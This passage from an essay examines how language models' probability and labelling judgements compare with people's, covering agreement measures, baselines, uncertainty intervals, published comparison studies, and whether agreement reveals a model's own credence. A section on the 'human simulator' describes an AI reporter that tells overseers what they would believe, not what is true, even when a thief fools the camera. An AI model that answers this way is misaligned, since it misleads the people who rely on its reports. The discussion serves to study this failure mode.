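The model does worse than people on the pairs that nobody disputed. It seems to do as well as people overall because it appears to outperform them on the pairs where people hardly agree. Elangovan and colleagues show with artificial data that even a random labeller can look as good as a human on such items, because once two people have disagreed, a third label cannot lower agreement further.

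The split exaggerates the model's shortfall, though. People agree perfectly in the second row because the researchers selected only unanimous pairs for it, and some of those were unanimous by chance. A fairer test would use some raters to sort the cases into disputed and undisputed, and others to measure agreement.

Distances behave differently from correlations here. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the total variation distance between a panel of nine models and the human shares on ChaosNLI rose from 0.19 on the third of items with the least disagreement to 0.35 on the third with the most. An average over all cases would hide this increase and would depend on how many disputed cases the researcher included. This is another reason to report disputed and undisputed cases separately, each with its own human–human figure.

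Texts that are hard for people can also be hard for models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave people and models the same written rules and the same texts. Models disagreed most with people, and with other models, on the texts where people disagreed among themselves. When a model departs from the majority on such a text, that is only weak evidence that it made a mistake.

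### Baselines

The weak baselines that help to test a correction also help readers to judge an agreement score. The simplest is the average human answer from the calibration set, given to every test case. In the five-event example that is 0.5 each time, with a mean gap of 0.24. The first model's gap of 0.12 removes half of that error:

$$1 - \frac{\text{model's gap}}{\text{baseline's gap}} = 1 - \frac{0.12}{0.24} = 0.5$$

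Word frequency is a good second baseline, because people may rate events described in familiar words as more likely, and a model may give such descriptions higher probabilities. The researcher fits a regression that predicts human ratings from the average frequency of the words, and perhaps the length of the text, and tests it on the held-out cases. If the regression predicts the ratings nearly as well as the model does, the agreement may have little to do with the events. Narayanan checked length in this way and found that the 32-billion-parameter model's scores followed the length of the summaries, but removing the effect of length only reduced the share of variance in the scores linked to which system wrote the summary from 0.40 to 0.37.

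The most demanding of these comparisons is with a small language model. In the same study, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had an average correlation of 0.13 with the experts, one with 1.5 billion had 0.41, and one with 32 billion had 0.55. The 1.5-billion model thus reached nearly three-quarters of the largest model's correlation with about a twentieth of its parameters. If a new model barely improves on a small one, the cases probably don't require much knowledge or reasoning.

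### Uncertainty and claims of equivalence

These figures would differ with other cases or raters, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. A program draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It resamples the human ratings for each drawn case in the same way, then recalculates the agreement across all the drawn cases. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Resampling both cases and ratings lets the interval reflect uncertainty in the human averages as well as variation between cases.

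The draws need to follow the study's design. If "chilling a drink using" appears with four endings, the program should draw all four together. Narayanan, for example, drew whole news articles, each with its 16 summaries. If the same 30 people rated every case, the program should draw whole people, since someone who rates everything high affects all the cases at once. To compare two models, it should score both on the same drawn cases. With few raters, the interval needs care, because redrawing ratings adds noise to averages that are already noisy, which tends to pull the resampled correlations down.

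Finding no significant difference between two scores does not show that they are the same, though researchers often conclude that it does. On Kostikova and colleagues' ten-label task, GPT-5 scored 0.500 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 0.485, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference was not significant ($p = 0.52$), but its 95% interval ran from −0.029 to 0.059, so the data are compatible with GPT-5 being ahead by more than a tenth of its score. A smaller study would have had a wider interval and a greater chance of finding no significant difference.

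To support a claim of equivalence, the researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, which must rule out both a difference above the margin and a difference below minus the margin. The two models above would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.08 but not with a margin of 0.03, so the researcher needs to justify the choice. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin on how much agreement varies between groups of human annotators.

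A one-sided test is enough to judge whether a model could stand in for a rater. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws cases and several human labels for each, replaces one label with the model's, and measures how far agreement within the group falls. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by clearly less than 10%. About 100 cases were often sufficient. An equivalence test would also fail a model that raised agreement too much, which makes little sense for a replacement. Passing shows that the model preserves what the raters have in common, but it could still ignore a minority's view entirely.

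### What a report of agreement must state

- Who the raters were, how many judged each case, and what they were asked.
- The model version, the prompt, the temperature, the number of replies per case, and any correction fitted to the numbers.
- How the cases were chosen, and how many were obvious or disputed, with results for each group.
- At least one measure of order and one of distance, with the formula for any measure that has several versions.
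- Agreement between people on the same cases, and the noise ceiling for the measure used.
- The scores of the baselines on the same test set.
- An interval for every main result, what was resampled to get it, and the margin behind any claim of equivalence.
- Calibration against outcomes, reported separately, wherever outcomes exist.

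## What comparisons of models and people have found

Language models often rank likelihoods much as people do. They match people's numerical estimates less reliably, and they are worst at reproducing how much people disagree. Much of the evidence comes from words, sentences and labels that were public before developers trained the models, so it supports weaker conclusions about unseen cases than the number of studies might suggest.

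### Probability words

A simple test is to ask what number a word such as "likely" stands for. For *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, researchers gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked each model ten times for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the averages with norms that Mosteller and Youtz pooled from 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", whose meanings leave little room for interpretation. They tended to rate the other expressions higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

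The human average of 37% for "possible" describes people's views poorly, because some take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. If everyone answered either 0% or 50%, about three-quarters would have to answer 50% for the average to be 37%. The models' 51% would then be close to the more common human reading, and would differ from the human average because it doesn't reflect the reading near zero. Several GPT-5 models gave more varied answers for "possible" when the prompt also asked for an explanation.

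The study's abstract stresses an upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence that models inflate their estimates more for these words than for positive ones is weak. The extra inflation had a mean of 2.1 points (p = 0.05) and a median of 0.9, and was not significant when the models had to explain their answers.

The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were also more symmetrical than people's. The human averages for the two words add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. The two don't have to total 100, so this is only another difference from people.

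The 19 models differed widely in consistency, which averages over them don't show. In a further test, each model turned a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turned its own word back into a number. The final number differed from the starting one by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 points for Llama 3 8B. Answering 50 every time would have given an average error of 25, and Llama 3 8B and three other models did no better than that.

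None of these cases was unseen, because the words are everyday vocabulary and the human norms were public long before the models existed. The close match in rank order shows that models have learned how people use the words, which is much easier than judging how likely a new event is.

Whether a model takes a statement to be true can also affect how it interprets a speaker's certainty about it. According to the summary in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Belem and colleagues found in 2024 that models assigned a higher probability to the same expression of uncertainty when they took the statement to be true. For example, a model might assign "likely" a higher probability in "Ann thinks it likely that Paris is in France" than in "Ann thinks it likely that Paris is in Spain", even though Ann is equally sure of both. People showed the same bias, but much more weakly.

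### Possible and impossible events

Judging whether an event is possible requires knowledge of the world as well as of words. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give possible events higher probabilities than impossible ones. They compared the probabilities that 35 models, which had only been pretrained, gave to paired sentences differing in one word. Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and each Mandarin one used 57. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

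One set of sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

Models could generally distinguish typical events, such as a doctor discovering a cure, from impossible ones, such as a stamp discovering a cure. They did worse when the possible event was unusual, and worse still when the impossible word was also related to the topic. On pairs like "guest" and "medication", every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, in both languages.

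Larger models did no better on these pairs. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Scores on the other English comparisons generally improved during training, but scores on these pairs never rose above chance. People in the study that supplied the English sentences rated the impossible ones as less plausible overall than the possible ones.

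Kauf and colleagues had earlier found that, overall, models give impossible sentences lower probabilities than merely implausible ones. Both results can be true, because an overall comparison can hide the pairs in which the impossible word is the one that fits the subject.

Much of this failure may come from using sentence probabilities rather than from ignorance of the world, since "medication" is a natural word in a sentence about a cure. In a regression, Michaelov and colleagues found that relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected the scores separately. A chat model might well answer correctly if asked directly whether a medication can discover a cure. The model's activations may also hold information that the sentence probability obscures, as in Lepori and colleagues' regressions on staying awake.

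The sentences cover only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. They came from psychology papers published in 2013 and 2021, so they may have been in some models' training data. That could hardly explain the failure, since training data that included one sentence in a pair would probably have included the other too.

### How people finish a sentence

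Comparing token probabilities with human responses is fairer when people also have to supply the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares the share of people who gave each word with the probability that Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters gave it. It uses 3,085 sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people.

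For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". The largest model's were "swarm", "bee" and a token that may have been the start of "hive". Across all the openings, the best model's probabilities correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who gave each answer, and the rank correlation was about the same.

The model was much further off on the size of the probabilities. It gave a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people had given. The match was better for words that almost nobody or almost everybody gave. Jacobs and Grobol also rescaled the probabilities to cover only the words that people had used, and the model still mostly gave those words too little. The true shortfall may be larger, because they used only the first token's probability for longer words, and a whole word cannot be more probable than its first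 token.

Even a perfect model of written text might fail this test, because people in such experiments tend to type the first word that comes to mind. Writers have more time to choose, so written text may contain a wider mix of words.

The model's partial success does not come only from repeating common phrases. Jacobs and Grobol also scored the words by how often they followed the preceding ones in Wikipedia, using sequences of up to five tokens. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.18 with people's answers, compared with 0.38 for the language model in the same analysis. Larger models' scores correlated more strongly with people's answers and depended less on such sequences.

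This is one of the better tests on unseen cases because psychologists wrote the openings for experiments, so the openings are unlikely to be in Pythia's training data. The models are small and date from 2023, but the larger ones did better, which suggests that current models would do better still, at least before chat tuning.

### Emotion labels

When people label the emotion in a text, several answers can be reasonable. Inoshita and colleagues gave four models 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people who chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". They asked each model to label every comment 40 times and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of labels and the human one. It ranged from 0.45 for Qwen3-8B to 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A much smaller classifier trained on the same collection came closer to the human labels, at 0.30.

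With so few annotators per comment, even a perfect model would show some divergence. But the models' divergence was also high on comments where all the annotators had agreed, at between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the trained classifier. This was partly because the models chose certain labels too often. For example, three of the four overused "disapproval" by 16 to 27 percentage points.

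Models agreed with people most when a comment contained an obvious clue. Their rates for "gratitude", which often comes with some form of "thank", correlated with people's at 0.63 to 0.76. For "realization", which a reader usually has to infer from context, the correlations were between 0.06 and 0.18.

Calibration with isotonic regression helped only a little. It reduced the divergence of three models by 12 to 14%, to about 0.5, and made Qwen3-8B's slightly worse. Qwen's divergence had been low partly because it chose "neutral" too often, which avoids large errors.

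The comments and their labels had been public since 2020, so the models' training data may have included both. The classifier may also have been trained on some of the same 2,000 comments, which would exaggerate its advantage.

The models' uncertainty about emotions only weakly tracked people's. The link seems clearer in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), where models chose the answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions that divided the three human annotators. Letting models express doubt explicitly may reveal uncertainty that barely shows when they answer the same question 40 times.

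### What written reasoning changes

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help them account for both sides of a disputed case. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using seven open-weight reasoning models and all 4,645 ChaosNLI items. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the answer options before and after it reasoned.

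Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the human shares in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but it did not always make the leading answer match the majority more often. On the MNLI items, this accuracy fell for five of the seven models, although the divergence also fell for most of them. Qwen3's accuracy, for instance, dropped from 69% to 64%, while its divergence improved from 0.093 to 0.080.

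Chen and colleagues gave each model the reasoning that the other models had written, to find out whether the reasoning text or the model reading it was responsible. They calculated how much of the variation in the results came from each. The table gives their figures for the MNLI items.

| Result | Due to the reasoning text | Due to the model reading it | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the leading answer matched the majority | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
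| How well the order of the options matched people's | 13.1% | 71.1% | 15.7% |
| Distance from the human shares | 8.7% | 83.3% | 8.1% |

The reasoning text almost completely determined which answer ranked first, but the division of the remaining probability depended mostly on the model reading the text. When Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning short, its influence on the leading answer was modest until near the end. The first seven-tenths of the text explained 18% of the variation in accuracy, and the first nine-tenths explained 65%. This is probably because reasoning often ends by stating an answer, which any model can copy, but rarely by estimating how many people would disagree.

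Chen and colleagues divided each option's raw score by the total instead of applying the softmax, which can make the probabilities much flatter. Scores of 20, 18 and 17 become 36%, 33% and 31% by their method, and 84%, 11% and 4% with the softmax. A flat distribution can be close to divided human opinion by accident, so the divergences need careful interpretation. For example, if people split 60/30/10, giving every label a third produces a divergence of about 0.08 with base-2 logarithms, similar to the models' scores on MNLI.

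Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the softmax and found the same division between the leading answer and the rest, so that finding is better supported than the claim that the models' probabilities were close to people's. ChaosNLI and its votes have been public since 2020, so its items do not count as unseen cases.

Training models to reason by rewarding verifiably correct answers can reduce their ability to predict where annotators will disagree. This may be because the training rewards settling on one answer, and a disputed case may not have a single correct answer.

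### When models agree with people as often as people do

Some results look much better for models. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and asked 13 models and three human coders the same yes-or-no question about each text. The coders were the researchers themselves, all PhD students. The texts may have been in the models' training data, but the coders' new labels could not have been.

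The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and divided the studies into two groups according to how well the coders agreed with one another.

| Studies | Between coders | Models and coders |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders. In the studies with higher human agreement, a model matched a given coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, and 66% when they did not.

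Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one study, agreement between the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. The weakest models got worse, perhaps because the new rules were longer. GPT-5.5 had helped draft the original instructions, which could have favoured the models, but the main findings held for three studies whose instructions the original researchers had written.

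Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts each, and the crowd workers agreed with the coders consistently less than the models did. Whether models do as well as people therefore depends on which people they are compared with. The coders were three PhD students who wrote the study, and they were unusually motivated.

Equal agreement with individual coders does not require a model to reproduce human disagreement. Suppose people split 60/40 on every text. Two randomly chosen people then agree 52% of the time:

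$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It appears to agree with people better than they agree with one another, even though it never gives the minority's answer. This may partly explain why, in the less reliable studies, the models agreed with the coders more than the coders agreed with one another.

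Combining the human answers into a single label makes the comparison more lopsided. With enough raters, the model in this example matches the combined label every time, while an individual still matches it only 60% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that in tests of models that grade summaries of computer code and other texts, scoring against the combined label often made models appear to equal or surpass people when raters disagreed.

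Ni and colleagues, whose work Inoshita and colleagues build on, found that models generally struggle to predict disagreement across a range of labelling tasks. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) starts from the same problem in models that rate texts, which can match average ratings closely but poorly reflect how individual ratings vary.

Agreement depends on the task as well as the measure. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models with people on judging whether an argument changes someone's mind. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-5.5, the best of the eight. Each model disagreed with the human labels in 41% to 46% of its judgements, and the models agreed considerably more with one another than with people.

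The difference may have arisen because Nakamura and colleagues' coders were applying written rules to a text, which a model can do equally well. Whether an argument changes someone's mind depends on what that person already believes, which may be hard to tell from the text. Another person might also predict the answer poorly, so the low scores are hard to judge without a measure of agreement between people.

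A model and a person can also seem to judge differently because they had different information. In the legal philosophy study, the annotators read a court's opinion and the dissent together. Every model the researchers plotted agreed better overall with the annotators when it read the two texts together than when it read them separately.

### Confidence on quiz questions

The comparisons so far concern labels and likelihoods, but people and models can also differ in how well their confidence matches whether their answers are right. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on this in a live quiz with 243 newly written questions. Each question has at least five sentences of clues, starting with the hardest, and a team can interrupt at any point to answer. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one can lose 5, so a team should interrupt early only if it has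 good reason to be confident.

For example, the answer to one question was Van Gogh's self-portraits, and its first clue was an obscure one about an artist who used a relative's genetic material to recreate a missing body part. GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues", while the human team waited and answered correctly.

The competition had 17 teams of experienced players and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. The models tended to interrupt with wrong answers more often than people did, and with right answers less often. A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because people usually had a better balance of right and wrong interruptions even though three-quarters of them were less accurate than the best models for most of a question. One player described the models as "quite bad at gauging how well they knew something".

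In a separate exercise, 15 players gave an answer after every clue and said whether they would interrupt, so Sung and colleagues could look only at moments when the answer was right. On most questions, people were more than 50% likely to interrupt at such moments, while the models stayed below 45%. As more clues appeared, people became more likely to commit to a right answer, while the models became less likely to do so.

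Within each subject, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong interruptions than the human players, while GPT-4 had a worse one. The best human teams were far ahead of the weakest, so the result of the comparison depends on which people take part.

The design put the models at some disadvantage. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and revised each question until it misled that model almost to the end. The researchers also used data from other questions to choose the level of confidence at which each model would interrupt. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.22 with stated confidence and 0.35 with token probabilities. The study has no such figure for people, because an interruption shows only that a person's confidence has passed some threshold.

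The questions were new, so this was a real test on unseen cases. But the models are now more than two years old, so we can use the figures as a historical baseline but not to judge how current models compare with people.

### Forecasts of open questions

A model may have read the answer to a quiz question even if the question itself is new, so forecasting tests use questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, for instance, regularly puts new questions about future events to models and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. It compares the models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts.

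A model could forecast better than the average member of the public and still do worse than the superforecasters. Anyone who claims that models match people should also give a date and the human scores on the same questions, because some months are much easier to forecast than others.

In forecasting, a model can match human opinion by copying the current prediction-market estimate if the prompt includes it. To forecast better than people, the model has to give different estimates from theirs. A developer who wants accurate forecasts would therefore gain almost nothing over the human average from a model that matched it very closely.

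### Order, level and spread

A model can agree with people on the order, level or spread of probabilities without agreeing on the other two. The 19 models ranked the probability words in the same order as people but put "possible" 14 points higher than people did. Of the models that rated the emotional tone of sentences, Qwen3-8B had the smallest gap from people's ratings but the lowest correlation with them on pleasantness. On ChaosNLI, reasoning could change which answer the model ranked first but had little effect on how it divided the remaining probability.

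The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the estimates are used. A company choosing the most promising of ten product ideas only needs them ranked correctly. If it multiplies each idea's chance of success by the expected profit, it also needs the level to be right, because an estimate of 51% instead of 37% raises the expected return by more than a third. A company that wants to know whether a product will divide its customers needs the spread of their judgements, and the evidence for relying on a model is weakest for spread.

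## Different ways a model could come to agree with people

Suppose people put the chance that a new café will still be open in a year at 66% on average, and a model also answers 66%. This match could arise in at least four ways. The model might have a credence of about 0.66 and report it. It might predict what raters would say. It might repeat a figure that often appears with similar wording in its training data. Or it might answer as a character set up by the prompt, such as a cautious bank adviser.

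The explanations differ in what should happen when the researcher changes the question or its setting.

| Change | Reports a credence | Predicts raters | Repeats patterns in text | Plays a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people misjudge the case | Follows the evidence, unless the model shares the mistake | Repeats the mistake | Follows the most common wording | Depends on the character |
| The prompt mentions that the raters own cafés | Little change | Moves towards owners' opinions | May change with the new words | Changes if the model answers as an owner |
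| The question has the same meaning but new wording | Little change | Little change | May change a lot | Little change |

These are only tendencies, and the explanations can combine. A model could have a credence about the café and still answer with its prediction of what raters would say. So evidence that it is predicting raters is evidence that its answer doesn't report its credence, but doesn't show that it has no credence.

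Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating a language model's training goal, predicting the next token, as a full description of what the trained network does. They attribute it to critics who conclude from this goal that patterns in text explain everything the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games just as well as the others, so it had not merely memorised games. But Millière and Buckner also cite later work suggesting that the same model relied on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. Success on new cases therefore doesn't show how unified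 a model's knowledge is.

### The human simulator

The idea that a model might predict raters has a well-known counterpart in AI safety. In the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the footage still looked normal. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a "reporter" to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal activity. People have to supply the correct answers, so the training can only include cases that people judge correctly.

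Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator puts the system's own information about the diamond into words. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person.

Chat models may face a similar pressure, because developers tune them on human feedback. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that such feedback may connect a model only to what the person giving it believes to be true. If raters reward a popular mistake, a model that reports the truth scores worse than one that predicts what the raters believe. Even feedback that rewards only correct answers cannot distinguish these two models on questions where people are right.

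### How well models predict people's answers

The human simulator was a thought experiment, but language models can predict people's responses to new material. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each version of the material. They then compared the simulated responses across versions to predict 469 experimental effects, such as how much a message changes people's opinions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *AI Forecasting*) reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

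GPT-4 might have read about some of these experiments, so Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online by the model's training cut-off. The correlations remained high, so recall of the results is unlikely to explain them. The model may still have relied on older experiments with similar messages, as a human forecaster would.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately than their order. According to a commentary by Bickley, its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. If two messages raise support for a policy by 3 points and 1 point, predictions of 6 and 2 put them in the right order but get both sizes wrong. Direct comparisons of models' and people's likelihood judgements often show the same pattern, with models ordering the cases well but getting the levels wrong. An imperfect predictor of raters'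 judgements would produce this pattern too, so it cannot count as a sign of credence.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Correlations across the 606 effects in these studies were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

In a second study, reported in *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* (冯, 2026), Rotem Monsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write two new personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook. Before 600 people filled them in, GPT-4 predicted the average answers and how answers to different questions would correlate. Its predictions were highly accurate for both questionnaires, although people's answers showed that the groups of traits in the astrology questionnaire were not very coherent. Predicting how people respond to astrological descriptions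 does not require astrology to be true. Monsa expects weaker results in other languages and cultures, because the models learned mainly from English text.

Predicting a group is easier than predicting its members. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which "digital twins", models set up to answer as particular individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views. But a rating study compares the model with an average of people's ratings, so this explanation only requires that the model can predict groups.

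In both the *Nature* study and Monsa's, the researchers asked the model to predict people's responses. The results show that it can do so when asked, but not that it also does so when asked only how likely a café is to survive. They do make this plausible enough that a researcher needs evidence against it before treating the model's answer as a credence.

### How far agreement should change our minds

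Bayes' rule shows how much agreement helps. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the model reports a credence, $R$ the hypothesis that it predicts raters, and $A$ the observed agreement:

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(R \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

Suppose $C$ and $R$ are the only two hypotheses and start out equally likely. If agreement has a probability of 0.80 under $C$ and 0.75 under $R$, observing it raises the odds of $C$ against $R$ from 1 to 1.07, and the probability that the model reports a credence from 0.50 to 0.52. These numbers are illustrative, but the result will be similar whenever both hypotheses make agreement likely.

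Closer agreement can even be evidence against the model having a credence of its own. A model that matches people nearly up to the noise ceiling also matches their mistakes, which may be more likely if it predicts raters than if it judges events for itself. If the probability of such a match were 0.50 for a model that predicts raters and 0.20 for one that judges for itself, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model judges for itself would fall from 0.50 to 0.29.

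Cases where people are known to be wrong are much more informative. Suppose the model's answers follow the evidence on such cases with a probability of 0.70 under $C$ and 0.10 under $R$. If they do follow it, even odds become 7 to 1, and the probability of $C$ rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The 0.70 is below 1 because a model can pick up a common mistake from its training data and believe it. The 0.10 is above 0 because a model that predicts raters might predict them badly. If the model repeats the mistake instead, the probabilities are 0.30 under $C$ and 0.90 under $R$, and the probability of $C$ falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

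Multiplying these odds for every additional case would be wrong, because cases can share a source. If one popular article corrects three of the mistakes, a model that has absorbed the article gets all three right for the same reason. The three cases then count as little more than one, and multiplying their odds to get 343 to 1, or a probability of 0.997, would overstate the evidence.

### Building cases where people are wrong

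The question about staying awake for five days is a poor test, although nearly half of the adults got it wrong. The records are easy to find, so a model that repeats text would also get it right. A better case has an answer that follows from information in the prompt and appears nowhere else. For example, a researcher could invent a town and describe what happened to its cafés after a year:

| | Busy street | Quiet street |
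|---|---|---|
| Chain cafés still open | 720 of 900 | 90 of 100 |
| Independent cafés still open | 30 of 100 | 360 of 900 |
| All cafés still open | 750 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |

The evidence supports about a 30% chance that an independent café on a busy street will survive. Someone who notices only that cafés on busy streets usually survive might say 75%. Many people may make this mistake when a text mentions the street totals before the other figures.

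A pilot study has to confirm that most raters do get the first case wrong. The researcher also needs a matching case in which the shortcut works. For example, a chain café on the same busy street has an 80% chance based on the evidence, close to the 75% that the shortcut gives. A model that has only learned to distrust obvious answers would do badly on this case. Some of the mistakes should make people's estimates too low and others too high, so that a model can't appear to have good judgement just by tending to give low numbers.

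This test would do little to distinguish a model that reports its own credence from one that predicts what experts would say. The question doesn't specify whose opinion to predict, and a chat model trained to be accurate may give the answer that a well-informed person would give. A statistician, for example, would say 30%. Suppose the model is equally likely at first to be reporting a credence, predicting ordinary raters or predicting experts, and that the evidence-based answer has a probability of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.65 under these three hypotheses. After the model gives that answer, the probabilities of the hypotheses become 0.48, 0.07 and 0.45. The test nearly rules out a prediction of ordinary raters but barely separates the other two hypotheses.

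Accurate models will usually resemble experts in any case. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts of the results of a large psychology experiment. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89 and the average forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87. Two sets of forecasts this close to the same results must correlate with each other at 0.55 or more:

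$$0.89 \times 0.87 - \sqrt{(1-0.89^2)(1-0.87^2)} \approx 0.55$$

GPT-4 would therefore have agreed with the experts to some degree whether or not it was predicting them.

A researcher can separate the hypotheses by asking the model for three numbers, each in a fresh conversation: the chance of the event, the average answer ordinary people would give, and the average answer experts would give. If the first number differs from the other two and is closer to the truth, predicting people's answers does not explain the model's estimate. The researcher must choose the cases before knowing the outcomes. If perfectly calibrated experts give each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 30 of the events will not happen, and choosing those 30 afterwards would make good judgement look like a mistake.

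Predicting experts and judging for oneself are also more alike than they seem. No expert has written about the invented town, so a model can only predict the statistician's answer by working out what the figures imply. It must do the same calculation to judge the case itself. Whether the result counts as the model's own belief is still disputed, and depends on what a belief is.

### Calibration without knowledge of the process

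Comparing the model with outcomes instead of people does not avoid the problem, because a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about how the events come about. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can become calibrated, in the long run, on any sequence of yes-or-no events. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method picks each outcome to spoil the forecasts, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the next random choice.

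A later, simpler version of the method shows how this is possible. The forecaster chooses from a fixed scale, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a running error for each value. The error is the number of times it rained after that forecast minus the number of times the forecasts implied, so a positive error means the forecasts were too low. The error for 0% can never be negative and the error for 100% can never be positive, so the scale must contain either a value with no error or two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster uses a value with no error if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random between the two neighbours.

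Suppose the running error is +3 for 40% and −1 for 50%. The forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Let $y$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. To see whether the old errors tend to grow, multiply each by the new error that would join it, and take the average:

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 3\,(y-0.4) + \tfrac34 \cdot(-1)\,(y-0.5) = 0.075$$

The outcome $y$ cancels out, so the opponent cannot change the result. The small remainder comes from the gap between 40% and 50%, and a finer scale makes it smaller.

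An ordinary chat model cannot be using this method when it answers a set of test questions, because the method requires the outcome after every forecast and the model is not told the outcomes. Good calibration on unseen cases is therefore more impressive than the theorem alone would suggest. Still, the theorem shows that calibration alone cannot establish that a forecaster understands the events, let alone that it has credences about them. The method can also achieve calibration without giving rainy days higher forecasts than dry ones, which is another reason to measure discrimination.

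### What a credence would have to be

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a credence, so how much a result matters depends on which view one accepts.

| View | What a credence requires | Best evidence | Value of agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that beliefs and desires explain well | Consistent, goal-directed answers and choices across many settings | Some, as part of a wider pattern |
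| Representationalism | An internal state that represents the proposition and helps to cause behaviour | Internal activity that carries the information and affects behaviour | Little, without knowledge of the cause |
| Truth as the standard | A state that is defective if it is false | Training that selects for truth, or contact with the world through perception | Little, and possibly misleading if training rewarded agreement |

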